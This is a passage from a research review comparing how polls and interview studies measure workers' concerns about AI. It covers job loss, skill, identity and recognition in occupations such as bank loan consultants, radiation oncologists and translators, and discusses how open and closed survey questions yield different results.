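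Anthropic's figure of 64% is an endorsement rate, the share of people who agree that they hold a concern when a pollster presents it to them. This rate depends heavily on which answers the pollster counts. Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried". Pew's 56% includes only people who were "extremely" or "very" concerned. Another 30% were "somewhat" concerned, and including them would raise Pew's figure to 86%. The two surveys also differ in other ways, so the numbers can't show whether concern rose or fell between them. Experiments with open and closed wording are needed to find out whether people would raise job loss without a list in front of them.

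Anthropic's written account of the results names seven of the 20 harms: job loss, cognitive dependency, misinformation, criminal use, surveillance, terrorism and AI "going rogue". None of these is about meaning, identity or dignity, and the account doesn't show whether any of the other thirteen is. Only three harms worried a majority of respondents, and every harm on the list worried at least a quarter. So if the list included loss of meaning or identity, between a quarter and a half of Americans said they were worried about it.

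In the same survey, Anthropic also asked people how well AI could perform 14 workplace tasks and how much AI involvement they wanted in their own jobs. Three quarters of respondents thought AI was at least as good as humans at research. But nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work, even for the tasks respondents rated AI best at, such as research and data analysis.

Someone who refuses help with a task that AI does well probably has reasons other than doubts about quality. They may want to protect their income, since handing a task to AI is a step towards being replaced. They may enjoy the task, take pride in it, or not want a manager to see how much of the job a machine can do. The survey shows that the preference is common but not why people hold it, which an interviewer would ask.

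### What the newest polls add

Polls are much better than interviews at showing how common a worry is. In September 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of US workers polled by Gallup worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete. A study of 20 frightened illustrators could not show that most workers do not have this worry. The Gallup figure is far below the 64% in Anthropic's survey who worried about job loss from AI. The questions and samples differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the difference between worrying about one's own job and worrying about jobs in general.

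Broader questions produce higher percentages that are harder to interpret. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an October poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre, in which eight in ten adults thought the government should prioritise protecting US workers as AI develops. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports the same poll and quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who could picture self-driving trucks running around the clock and whose main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. The eight in ten could include people in his position, parents worried about their children's prospects, and people whose own jobs are safe but who think the government should protect workers. They may also disagree about whether protection means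 slowing AI down or paying for retraining.

*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes another October poll, in which Axios and the polling firm CivicScience surveyed more than 7,300 adults and found that people expect AI to bring economic growth but not jobs. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues also expected somewhat faster growth and lower labor force participation if AI progresses rapidly, though they thought that much progress unlikely by 2030.

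Polls can also compare groups, which interview studies usually have too few people to do. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who did not use AI at all. Experience with AI may reassure people, or people with secure jobs may be more willing to use it. Either way, the older workers in the interview study by Nayak and colleagues may have been less worried than people who avoided ChatGPT, because nearly all of them used it.

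Fear of losing work may be less partisan than fear of AI generally. Democrats and Republicans were five points apart on job loss in Anthropic's survey, at 67% and 62%. In a September 2026 poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI generally "very serious", a 24-point gap, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The polls are almost a year apart, so some of the difference between these gaps may reflect a change in opinion over time.

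Repeated polls can track a concern over time. The share of workers in Gallup's poll who feared that technology would make their jobs obsolete rose by seven points in a year. Pew asks a more general question, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The "more concerned" share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has barely changed since. It was 51% in 2024 and 52% in summer 2026, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey* for the 2026 figure. However, Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found that concern was rising among the young.

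Some survey trends appear to be about AI even though the survey question isn't. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) describes a series of polls asking how concerned people are that those who want work can't find it. In July 2022, 27% were very concerned, and the share had risen sharply by October 2026. Brown and Rothschild suggest that fear of AI may be part of the reason, but a slow job market would produce the same answers.

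Pollsters also have to keep asking the same question to measure a trend, so it is hard to make up later for a concern they left out at the start. Anthropic plans to repeat its survey regularly and to change its scope as new topics become important, so it could add a question about professional identity. But there would be no earlier figure to compare with the first result, and later surveys couldn't show how many people had already lost their professional identity by 2026.

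## What workers in exposed occupations have said

Polls show how many people worry about AI and jobs, but rarely what those people expect to lose besides pay. Several groups of researchers have asked workers in person, and the answers depend heavily on whether AI had already taken over part of the job before the interview. Some workers, such as a loan consultant who is no longer allowed to approve loans, describe changes that have already happened. Others, such as a programmer who wonders whether ChatGPT will one day write all his code, are making forecasts, which can be as wrong as anyone else's.

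Most of the people in these studies still worked in the occupation they talked about, so their accounts are better evidence about losing the main tasks of a job than about unemployment.

### Loan consultants who no longer decide on loans

The clearest case of AI displacement comes from a large German bank. For *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021) interviewed 64 people between January and December 2019: 39 of the bank's loan consultants, 14 of its managers and 11 employees of the company that supplied its lending software.

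The software, which the researchers call CleverLoan, handles private loans of up to $100,000. Earlier versions only made recommendations, which consultants could change or ignore, but since 2017 it has made the decision. The consultant types in the customer's details, and within minutes the system approves or rejects the loan and sets the terms. The consultant can't overrule the result and doesn't know the criteria behind it, but still has to explain it to the customer. CleverLoan learns from repayment records and is not a language model, so the interviews describe an older technology. They are still useful because none of the later studies describes such a complete transfer of a job's main task.

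Consultants who had held the job before the change remembered it as a respected position. They had thought of themselves as problem solvers, and one compared the role to being a mayor or a pastor, someone people could always go to for advice. After the change, one felt "more like a data entry assistant". Another said that anyone could do the remaining work, which was "not really great for my self-esteem". These veterans kept their jobs but felt that the bank respected them less and now thought more highly of its IT consultants.

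The most dramatic account comes from the former head of the software supplier, who said that the consultants had been left asking, "What is actually the sense of my being here?" The consultants' own words are milder, and they are the better evidence because he was describing other people's feelings.

The same software meant a promotion for a second group of consultants. They were new to lending, many of them from the service counter or reception, and could do the job only because the software now made the decision. One was glad she or he could show a disappointed customer the rejection and avoid a long discussion. Another liked getting help from the supplier through the system, because "you don't have to tell your colleagues you didn't know it".

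Both groups had the same job description and did the same tasks, but they had done different work before. If a questionnaire had asked all 39 consultants whether AI had made their job better or worse, the average answer might have been near the middle, hiding both the promotions and the demotions. An analyst could avoid this by also asking about previous experience, but would first have to know that it mattered. Strich and colleagues noticed the split only when they sorted the interview passages.

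Some veteran consultants tried to win back a little of their authority by changing the data. CleverLoan rejected people who had recently moved to Germany but did not always verify how long they had lived there, so a consultant could enter two years instead of one and get an approval. One consultant reported doing this for customers who seemed nice, and perhaps also "in order to get back a certain capability". The supplier's former head confirmed that his company could see such changes and usually let isolated cases pass. Because the consultants risked trouble with their employer, the changes are stronger evidence than a complaint would be that they wanted their authority back, although kindness to customers may explain some of it.

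Other veterans found new uses for their experience. They phoned customers who had applied for credit elsewhere and offered to combine their debts, or used the time they saved to sell savings plans. They also told the interviewers that the newcomers would be helpless if the system went offline.

The bank took the decision away from consultants because it blamed high default rates on their inconsistent judgments, and defaults fell after it introduced CleverLoan. Strich and colleagues illustrate the old process with a consultant who approves a loan for a long-standing customer because she knows him, even though his account is sometimes overdrawn and he still owes money to another bank. A stranger with the same finances might have been refused. The consultants lost something that mattered to them, but giving it back would not necessarily leave the bank or its customers better off.

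### Cancer specialists who kept the final say

Radiation oncology staff kept the authority that the loan consultants lost, but many still described a loss. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed the first 12 months of an AI planning tool's use at a North American hospital group with five sites. The tool, a commercial product the researchers call RadPlan, drafts radiation plans, which must deliver enough radiation to destroy a tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. Clinicians then review and adjust the drafts.

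The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists (the specialists who draw up radiation treatment plans) and 8 hospital administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and sat in on 52 sessions in which staff talked through their work as they did it.

With RadPlan, planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better by the hospital's usual measures. But the researchers noticed that a dosimetrist who normally produced three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. When they asked her about it in an interview, she said, "Maybe I'm skipping some of my usual tinkering." She might never have mentioned this if nobody had watched her work first. The hospital's figures would not have shown the change either, because the plans were still good enough.

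By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. One thought she would struggle to keep up with her cases without RadPlan. The researchers asked a couple of staff to make a plan without the tool, and it took them longer than it used to. This informal workshop exercise supports what the dosimetrists said but doesn't measure how much skill they had lost.

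Oncologists and physicists talked more about judgment. A senior oncologist said he used to sense at once when something was wrong with a complex plan, but now the feeling came less often. "My intuition is rusting," he said. Nobody tested his intuition, and he was unsure whether he was just using it less. Others said they double-checked themselves against the AI and doubted themselves even when they disagreed with it.

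Early on, some staff called RadPlan a teammate or an assistant. Later, they worried about becoming "AI babysitters", "button-pushers" or "bystanders in their own practice". According to Ehsan and colleagues, they were less afraid of being replaced than of keeping a job that had lost much of its meaning.

The researchers treat this as a loss of dignity as well as identity, but the evidence for lost dignity is weaker. Someone who becomes a bystander in their own practice has lost control, and perhaps a sense of who they are, but the staff did not report being treated with less respect. A few suspected that administrators might come to see clinicians as "just expensive supervisors for the AI", though the administrators took no such step during the study. The staff had already lost at least some of their skill, but they only feared losing their standing.

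The study's methods also limit what it can show about change over time. The researchers spread the 24 interviews across the year, but their participant list marks 24 people as interviewed, so each person seems to have had one interview. Comparing early and late interviews therefore means comparing different people. The workshops are a better guide to change because many staff attended several of them. The remark about rusting intuition came from an oncologist who attended four workshops and is not on the list of interviewees. Some quotations also have labels that don't match the list, such as a physicist numbered 14 in a group of 12, so it is safer to rely on what several people reported than on any single quotation.

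One oncologist said this kind of loss attracts so little attention because professionals like them are too well paid for unemployment benefits and "invisible in job loss statistics".

### Call centre agents and translators

AI can also make a job harder without taking much of it away. For a McGill University master's thesis, *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and the Quest for Sociological and Political Imagination*, Oder (2023) interviewed call centre agents in Vienna. Their automated tools worked badly, and Oder found that this added to the agents' emotional labour, the effort of managing one's feelings as part of the job.

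The agents did not conclude that AI threatened their jobs, apparently because the tools' faults convinced them that automation was a long way off. Oder sees this as a failure of "sociological imagination", meaning that the agents did not connect their own troubles with a wider change in the labour market. The company's works council, which represents employees, made that connection but had not turned it into political demands.

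A simpler explanation for the agents' confidence is that they dealt with a bad tool every day, which gave them good evidence about that tool but very little about the ones that would follow. Oder finished the thesis in July 2023, and the agents' view of their prospects is now dated. Silence about job loss is also hard to interpret, because workers who don't mention it may be safe, or they may only have seen AI that works poorly.

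Translators have worked with machine translation for much longer. *You Sneak the Human Back in* (Giustini, Muszyński and Pulignano, 2026), the largest of these interview studies, draws on 110 interviews with professionally trained translators across Europe who worked with both older machine translation and generative AI such as ChatGPT. Giustini and colleagues found that these tools encouraged clients and employers to treat creativity as a means to speed and efficiency. The employer of an in-house translator in an earlier study similarly wanted everything faster.

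But the translators still practised their craft. They worked closely with clients to fit a text to its readers, and used machine output as raw material for their own versions. They discussed ethical and creative problems with other translators. Some even found room for interpretation in post-editing, which people in the trade often dismiss as "scum work". Giustini and colleagues conclude that the technology can extend a translator's creative freedom.

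This seriously challenges the idea that post-editing always destroys the work. But it depends on having a client who is willing to talk and enough time to do more than correct mistakes, and many translators may lack these. Someone who gets a low rate and a short deadline may have neither, and someone who no longer gets any texts has no work to reinterpret.

In a survey of native English and Chinese speakers, Mao and Zheng found that relying too heavily on generative AI, especially for complex tasks, negatively affected translators' roles and identities. The direction of this effect is uncertain, because people who already feel less like translators may be quicker to hand their hardest work to AI.

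### Software engineers who expected others to lose out

Most people in the remaining studies had not lost their main tasks, and many were talking about what might happen. Schmitt, Gajos and Mokryn (2024), in *Generative AI in the Software Engineering Domain*, interviewed six junior and five senior engineers at a medium-sized American software company between June and August 2023. Eight of the 11 used generative AI, mainly ChatGPT, and the company left the choice to them, subject to rules about confidential data.

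Junior engineers liked the speed of AI tools but worried that they would not learn enough. One tried to work through problems alone before asking ChatGPT, because going straight to it "harms me in the long run". Another wanted to take some pride in the work and not have it all "spit out of the machine".

The senior engineers, who already had the skills, were more concerned about responsibility. One expected that senior staff would have to watch the advice AI gave to juniors. Another wanted people to write their own code, even if it was no better than AI's, because someone who had written and understood it could take responsibility for it and fix it later.

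Hardly anyone thought their own job was in danger. A junior engineer said ChatGPT's code was about 95% right and the remaining mistakes would be fairly simple to fix, but was concerned only "for people who come after me". Another noted that people used ChatGPT to write code and scripts, "which is, in fact, my entire job", but couldn't imagine trusting the result. Senior engineers pointed to junior staff and customer support as the jobs in danger.

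Schmitt and colleagues interpret this as a way of protecting one's occupational identity. They may be right, and in the polls, too, more people worry about jobs in general than about their own. But an engineer who saw ChatGPT make mistakes in the summer of 2023 could also have judged the tool fairly and underestimated its successors. Both explanations lead to the same interview answer, so a researcher would need to interview the same engineers again after the tools had improved to tell them apart.

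Engineers who keep their jobs may still lose the part that carries prestige. Melegati (2026), in *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals*, points out that AI could turn developers into testers of machine-written code. Programmers have long looked down on testing. Melegati cites a survey of 220 software professionals in four countries in which people described testers as second-class citizens who are blamed for poor quality and struggle for recognition. A developer who moves from writing code to checking it would be in much the same position as a translator who moves to post-editing.

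Melegati's paper is a research plan with no new interviews, so this is a hypothesis. It also points to a gap in the evidence from Schmitt and colleagues, who compared juniors with seniors at one company but not developers with testers. A tester might welcome a change that a developer would resent, as the newcomers at the bank did.

### Waiters, doctors and IT workers on their future

A worker could end up with better hours and a less satisfying job, or the reverse. To explore this, Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian asked separately about "decent" and "meaningful" work in *AI in the Workplace* (2026). Decent work covers basic conditions such as hours, pay and security. Meaningful work covers parts of the non-wage value of work, such as autonomy, relationships with colleagues, social image and recognition.

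Between January and April 2024, researchers held one-hour interviews with eight IT workers, eight restaurant and bar staff, and eight doctors. Each person first described their current job and then imagined doing it with AI.

The doctors' answers showed most clearly that AI could improve some parts of a job while worsening others. None of the doctors thought their current hours were appropriate, and five expected AI to shorten them. But half of them expected to get less credit for their work, and half of them expected to lose some autonomy. One explained that doctors earn respect by remembering small details about patients that their colleagues miss. If AI gave every doctor the same reminder, patients would benefit, but "the respect will be nothing great because we all remember the same thing". This is close to the loss in Gans's economic model, where a machine reduces the difference that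 a person makes.

Six of the eight restaurant and bar staff expected no change in their hours because customers would still come at the same times. All eight expected their social standing to rise because people would know they could work with AI. Five thought they would have less contact with colleagues. One called this horrible because the point of working with people was that "you can talk with them and laugh together".

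Eighteen of the 24 workers (six in IT, five service staff and seven doctors) expected their jobs to remain meaningful with AI. Three other service workers already found their jobs boring and expected that to continue. For people like them, Korinek and Juelfs may be right that work provides little besides pay. Nine of the 24 expected their jobs to become less secure.

Five of the eight IT workers and six of the eight doctors in the study by Ghosh and colleagues expected no change in their social image. One of the other two doctors thought that respect for doctors would become more genuine. The published summary makes the threat to their standing look larger by reporting that both groups expected a decline. The researchers counted an item as declining even when opinion was divided between "no change" and "decline", because they thought any expected decline showed a risk. That is a reasonable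 way to look for risks, but a reader who saw only the summary would probably think that most doctors feared for their reputation.

The comparison between occupations is also uncertain. The researchers let each participant choose which AI to imagine, and the choices ranged from software plug-ins to robots that served food. All the IT workers already used tools such as ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, while only two of the service workers had tried ChatGPT. Six of the eight doctors worked in Asia, and seven of the eight service workers in Europe. Some of the contrast between doctors and service workers may come from where they lived or which AI they imagined.

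### Professionals who came to value their work more

*Generative AI and Changes to Knowledge Work* (Butollo, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a Weizenbaum Institute study, provides the main evidence against a story of steady loss. It draws on 14 interviews, held between May 2023 and March 2024, with 16 experts in Germany from programming, science and coaching (helping clients with personal or professional goals). Butollo and colleagues found that using and debating generative AI had helped people in these fields work out what was central to their profession, and had made it seem more valuable.

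The programmers did not think of themselves as people who produce code. One said coding took up only 30 to 40% of the job, and the rest was meetings and other technical work. Using AI felt familiar because programmers had always copied code from websites. They still needed to know the programming language well enough to judge whether an answer was good.

For the scientists, the core of their work depended on the discipline. One said that a biochemist could have ChatGPT write a description of methods without giving up much, because the research lay elsewhere, but that for a humanities scholar, writing and rewriting the text was the research. A coach described a client with a deep-rooted belief of never doing enough. The case was so difficult that the coach wondered whether to take it on, and questioned whether a chatbot would recognize when to stop.

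Butollo and colleagues argue that a profession involves more than its individual tasks. Its members also know how to frame a problem, prepare the work and interpret the result, and much of this knowledge comes from experience and is hard to write down. If they are right, a high exposure score could exaggerate the threat to a profession.

Many of these experts' remarks resemble those of the American engineers, but the two research teams interpreted them differently. When an engineer called ChatGPT "just another tool", Schmitt and colleagues took it as a defence of the engineer's identity. Butollo and colleagues took similar remarks as evidence that experts had recognised the lasting value of their skills. The remarks alone don't show which interpretation is right. If professionals keep redefining the core of their work as whatever AI can't do yet, self-protection is the better explanation.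 If they still name the same core after the tools have improved, and clients still pay for it, they were probably right about its value.

Some of the 16 experts also had less at stake than an ordinary worker would. They included people from professional associations, a research funder, a publisher and a company that provides generative AI services. An association has good reason to stress the skills its members have that machines lack. Unlike the loan consultants, none of the quoted experts described losing the main part of their work.

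Even so, several worried about skills. Senior programmers feared that juniors who relied on ChatGPT would not gain the experience needed to spot its mistakes. An expert on good scientific practice warned that researchers who let AI write their abstracts would eventually lose the ability to summarise their own work. Butollo and colleagues themselves mention concerns that AI could weaken professions as cheap "good enough" versions replace better work.

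In December 2023, they also surveyed 105 people in IT, 106 in science and 120 in coaching and similar jobs. Survey answers differed only slightly between the three fields, but the interviews showed important differences in what skill, creativity and authenticity meant to people in each. This could happen if people chose the same survey answer for different reasons. However, the survey respondents were regular AI users from Europe and the United States, while the interviewees were experts in Germany, so some of the contrast may come from who took part.

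Other studies include workers who benefited from AI or found ways to limit the damage. The bank's newcomers felt promoted, and many of the translators kept their creative control. In the radiation oncology study, one clinician made at least one plan a week without AI. A physicist organised a weekly staff bet on what RadPlan would suggest, with a free coffee for the winner.

The researchers also added a display to RadPlan that showed staff which colleagues had changed earlier plans, and why, because staff had said that they accepted suggestions without knowing the reasons for them. Staff said the display made them less likely to accept suggestions blindly. One physicist enjoyed seeing colleagues correct the AI because it "reassures me that I am still needed". Ehsan and colleagues did not compare these staff with a group that lacked the display, so its effect is uncertain. But their responses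 suggest that the same technology can do more or less damage depending on how an employer sets it up.

### The concerns that recur

Five concerns come up repeatedly in discussions of AI and work: identity, recognition, skill, control and shame about using AI. For each concern, the table counts how many of the seven interview studies in this section included at least one worker who described it as a loss or a worry. It does not measure how many workers have each concern.

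| Concern | Number of studies | Which studies |
|---|---|---|
| Control over one's work | 4 of 7 | Strich and colleagues; Ehsan and colleagues; Schmitt and colleagues; Ghosh and colleagues |
| Skill | 4 of 7 | Strich and colleagues; Ehsan and colleagues; Schmitt and colleagues; Butollo and colleagues |
| Professional identity | 4 of 7 | Strich and colleagues; Ehsan and colleagues; Schmitt and colleagues; Ghosh and colleagues |
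| Recognition | 3 of 7 | Strich and colleagues; Ehsan and colleagues; Ghosh and colleagues |
| Shame about using AI | 0 of 7 | None directly |

The call centre study is not in the table because its main findings were extra emotional labour and a lack of concern about automation. Giustini and colleagues are also left out because they mainly report how translators kept control of their work. Nayak and colleagues' interviews with older workers in India would add to the count for identity, since one architect worried about losing hand sketching.

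Control, skill and identity have the best support, because workers whose tasks had already changed raised all three. The evidence for recognition is more mixed, because loan consultants said they had already lost respect, while the cancer specialists and the doctors mostly expected to lose it.

The researchers' questions prompted some of these results. Strich and colleagues asked the loan consultants how their view of their profession had changed, and Ghosh and colleagues asked every participant about autonomy and recognition. Such answers fall somewhere between a mention rate and an endorsement rate, because the interviewer chose the topic but the worker decided what to say about it. The radiation oncology study provides the strongest evidence of spontaneous concern, since staff began making worried remarks a few months in, and those remarks led the researchers to change the tool.

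Nobody quoted in the seven studies said they were ashamed of using AI. Some worried that using it could hurt a person's reputation, but people can worry about that without feeling ashamed. An IT worker imagined a colleague deciding that AI did all his work and asking, "why should [he] talk to [me]?" An interviewee from a research funder warned that a researcher's disclosure of using AI might influence reviewers.

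Workers may not tell an interviewer that they use AI because they are ashamed of it or because of their employer's rules. At the American software company, one senior engineer said that official policy ruled out ChatGPT for work and that, as far as he or she knew, employees typically didn't use it for daily tasks. The same engineer said that ChatGPT had cut a week's work to three or four days.

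## Whether the form of the question hides a concern

If a pollster's list of answers leaves out a concern, people who have that concern may pick something else. Researchers can find out how often this happens by asking two similar groups the same question but giving only one group the list. The best-known experiment of this kind was about what people want from a job.

### What people most prefer in a job

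In *The Open and Closed Question* (1979), the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job. One group chose from five answers on a card. The other group heard only that people look for different things in a job, and answered in their own words. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reports the results.

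| What people preferred | With the card | Without the card |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | Somewhat lower |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Important work and a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% (labelled "stimulating work") |
| Satisfaction, liking the job | Not on the card | 17.0% |
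| Pleasant or enjoyable work | Not on the card | 15.4% |
| Working conditions | Not on the card | 14.9% |

When people had the card, 99% of their answers were among its five options. Without it, nearly 60% of answers were not on the card. People whose real answer is missing evidently don't object much and pick the closest option instead. The published percentages don't show that this has happened.

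These results are some evidence against the suspicion that polls hide the non-wage value of work. The card offered accomplishment as an answer, and 59% chose it, nearly three times the share who gave a comparable answer unprompted. The unprompted answers about stimulating work, satisfaction and enjoyment add up to about 54%, so the closed question may have measured fairly well how many people put the work itself first. But it did not distinguish doing something important from having a pleasant day, which matters if AI takes away one and leaves the other.

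By contrast, hardly anyone mentioned promotion unprompted, but one person in six chose it from the card. The percentages don't show whether the card reminded people of something they really wanted or whether promotion merely sounded like a sensible thing to want.

Schuman and Presser checked whether their first list was the problem by building a new one from the answers people had given in their own words and running two more experiments. The new list covered only 58% of the open answers, up from roughly 40%. Even for the five categories that the open and closed questions shared, the percentages still differed. A pollster who interviewed translators and turned their concerns into a list should therefore expect a better list, but not the same results as an open question would give.

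Respondents can also extend the list themselves. Salganik's *Wiki surveys* describes a project in which the New York City Mayor's Office started with 25 ideas for a greener city, showed people two at a time and asked which was better. Anyone could add an idea, which the office then reviewed. In about four months, 1,436 people added 464 ideas, and eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from them. This shows how much a careful starting list can leave out. It doesn't show that residents had better ideas than officials, because the new ideas would have outnumbered the originals by nine to one even if the office had approved only half of them. A survey of AI's harms at work could let workers add to its list in the same way.

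The form of the question can also change comparisons between groups. In the first job experiment, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement from the card, but the open answers showed no such difference. In the later experiments, people with more education were less likely to choose job security from the list, but the open answers showed no clear pattern. So a difference in worry between, say, daily users of AI and people who avoid it might depend partly on how the pollster asked.

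These experiments can show only that the two forms of question disagree, not that the open answers were the true ones, because, as Kalton and Schuman point out, nobody has a record of a person's real opinion to check an answer against. Schuman and Presser found indirect evidence that a well-built closed question sometimes classifies people more accurately than an open one. In their later book, quoted in Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), they reported no strong support for the view that open questions are superior, but thought that eliminating them "would be a serious mistake". They also warned that the wording of an open question can steer people in unintended ways. Closed questions came to dominate surveys mainly because, as Salganik notes, they are much easier to process.

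### How one population gives 20% and 53%

A little arithmetic shows why the two forms disagree so much. Let p be the share of people who hold a concern, and m the fraction of those people who raise it without being offered it. The share of everyone who raises it is the mention rate:

mention rate = p × m

Now suppose the pollster offers the concern instead. A fraction e of the people who hold it agree, and so does a fraction a of the people who don't. The endorsement rate counts both:

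endorsement rate = p × e + (1 − p) × a

Suppose 400 of 1,000 translators feel that their clients respect them less because of AI (p = 0.40). If half of those 400 bring it up themselves (m = 0.5), the mention rate is 20%. If the survey lists it as an item, 380 of the 400 might agree (e = 0.95), along with 150 of the other 600 (a = 0.25), for a total of 530 people, or 53%. Both rates differ from the true share of 40%, and 28% of the people who agreed don't hold the concern.

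People may agree to a concern they don't have, as there is good evidence that the form of a question affects their answers. In one of Schuman and Presser's experiments, 59.6% agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. When the statement put the blame on social conditions instead, only 43.2% disagreed. If people had responded only to the content, the two figures would have matched. Schuman and Presser also asked about proposed laws that few people, if any, could have heard of, and 30% gave an opinion. That fell to 10% or less when the question offered "no opinion" as an answer.

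Some of the 150 may also be sincere. A translator who has never thought about her clients' respect might read the item, remember an email from last week and start to worry. Whether she already had the concern depends partly on how we define a concern, so p is less precise than the formula suggests.

A pollster who knew e and a could work backwards to the true share:

p = (endorsement rate − a) / (e − a)

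Pollsters don't usually know e, the share of people with a concern who endorse it when asked, or a, the share of people without the concern who agree anyway. The estimate of how many people have the concern depends heavily on a. With an endorsement rate of 53% and e at 0.95, the true share would be 56% if a were 0, and 24% if a were 0.4. Anthropic's 64% for job loss has the same problem. The share of people who mention a concern unprompted gives a minimum for the true share, as long as people don't volunteer concerns they don't have.

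Mention rates can also mislead by changing the order of concerns. Suppose 40% of translators worry about income and 40% worry about their professional identity, but half of the first group mention their worry and only a tenth of the second group do. The mention rates would be 20% and 4%, and a reader would conclude that income worries were five times as common. Income is easier to describe in one line than the loss of a professional identity, and people expect a survey about AI and work to be about income.

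### What Americans wrote about the risks of AI

The Pew Research Center has used both closed and open-ended questions in its surveys on AI. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports on a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, 57% of whom rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew then asked half of the sample to explain their rating, and 1,515 people who had rated the risks high were asked "What is the main reason?" and given an empty box for their answer.

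The most common reason, at 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections. Most of these people wrote that AI makes us dependent or lazy, or makes us think less. Damage to accurate information (18%), loss of human control (17%) and criminal or other bad uses (11%) came next. Only 9% wrote about job loss, according to the full results from Pew Research Center (2025). Another 16% left the answer blank.

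Concern about job loss appears much more widespread when surveys ask closed questions. In Pew's survey of late summer 2024, 56% of the public were extremely or very concerned about it. *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (Davis, 2025) reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults in August 2025, two months after Pew asked its open-ended question. The poll asked how concerned people were about a series of AI topics, and more than 70% were concerned about job loss. Pew Research Center (2026) found that by June 2026, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, though people can expect job losses without fearing them.

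The gap between closed and open questions is much smaller for the weakening of human abilities than for job loss. In the June 2025 survey, 51% were extremely or very concerned that people would get worse at doing things on their own, and 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively. Both figures are about twice the 27% who raised the subject themselves, whereas the closed-question figure for job loss is about six times the open-question one. Job loss also ranks slightly ahead of weakened abilities when pollsters offer both concerns, but far behind when people choose what to write.

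Much of this gap comes from what Pew asked. In the open question, Pew asked for the main reason, so someone who feared job loss but feared deepfakes more might have written only about deepfakes. The 56% and 9% therefore don't contradict each other. Pew also put the question only to people who had rated the risks high. The topic of a question strongly affects what people think of. Pew asked about risks to society, which may bring to mind crime or loss of control before redundancies. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Perceptions of US Labor Market Trends* summarises surveys by a researcher named Ladreit, who used open and multiple-choice questions about work. Automation was people's biggest concern when they looked ahead to the future of work.

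The 27% may also be too high as a measure of what people raise unprompted. In Pew's published list of questions, the item about people's ability "to do things on their own" comes just before the ratings of benefits and risks. If respondents saw the questions in that order, Pew had just asked them how much this worried them. None of the questions listed before the box mentioned jobs. Schuman and Presser found that earlier questions can have very large, hard-to-predict effects on later answers. Pew could have checked for this by giving half the respondents the empty box first.

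Neither form of the question brought out the losses that loan consultants and radiation oncologists described to interviewers. Pew's categories for the open answers include "make us less human" (3%) and harm to education and art or artists (4%), but none for dignity or professional identity. Some people may have written about these things, and Pew may have counted their answers under "other" (6%) or job loss. Still, such answers can't have been common, so an open question about society as a whole is not enough to bring these losses out.

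### What comes to mind first

A survey meant to find people's own concerns should ask its broadest question before it suggests any answers. The economists Ferrario and Stantcheva (2022), in *Eliciting People's First-Order Concerns*, did this in two surveys about income and estate taxes, which 5,140 US residents answered in 2019. They first asked for people's "main considerations" about the tax, then asked what a good tax system would look like and what was wrong with the current one. They left questions about particular effects, such as what higher taxes on top earners would do to the economy, until later.

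In their open answers, people wrote mostly about who pays and whether it is fair. Few in any political group mentioned efficiency, which Ferrario and Stantcheva identified by phrases such as "hurt economy" and "work less". An economist writing a list of answers would almost certainly include those effects, and many respondents would probably tick them, even though most people don't think of them first. Surveys about AI and jobs may hide people's concerns in the same way, since economists and pollsters usually write the questions and think first of employment and growth.

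But a concern that people don't mention first may still matter to them. Ferrario and Stantcheva describe some open answers as gut reactions from people who haven't thought much about the subject, and in the income tax survey 28% said they didn't know enough to answer properly. A bank clerk whose employer announced an AI system last week may not have had much time to think about it, unlike a translator who has spent a year correcting machine output.

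Some evidence suggests that people who don't mention a concern usually don't feel it strongly. *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer 1991) tested this in an experiment and found that open answers, on balance, reflect the concerns that are important to people. An earlier study of political surveys, *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (Geer 1988), found that nearly everyone answered open questions, and that the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the subject rather than unable to express themselves. Anyone who claims that workers are silently grieving for their professional identity has to explain why they would be an exception. Workers may be embarrassed to mention the loss, or may have no common phrase for it.

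Counting phrases can also understate a concern that has no common name. Ferrario and Stantcheva warn about this in word clouds, which print common phrases in larger type. A thought that people express in many different ways looks rarer than it is, while a subject with its own buzzword looks more common. "Job loss" is a ready-made phrase, but a translator who has lost her craft might write "it's not really translating any more" or "they used to ring me", and a search for "identity" would find neither.

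Respondents can also use the same word for different concerns. Liberals and conservatives mentioned fairness about equally often in the tax surveys, but Ferrario and Stantcheva conclude that the two groups meant very different things by it. "Respect" could be just as ambiguous in a survey of translators.

### What takes an interviewer

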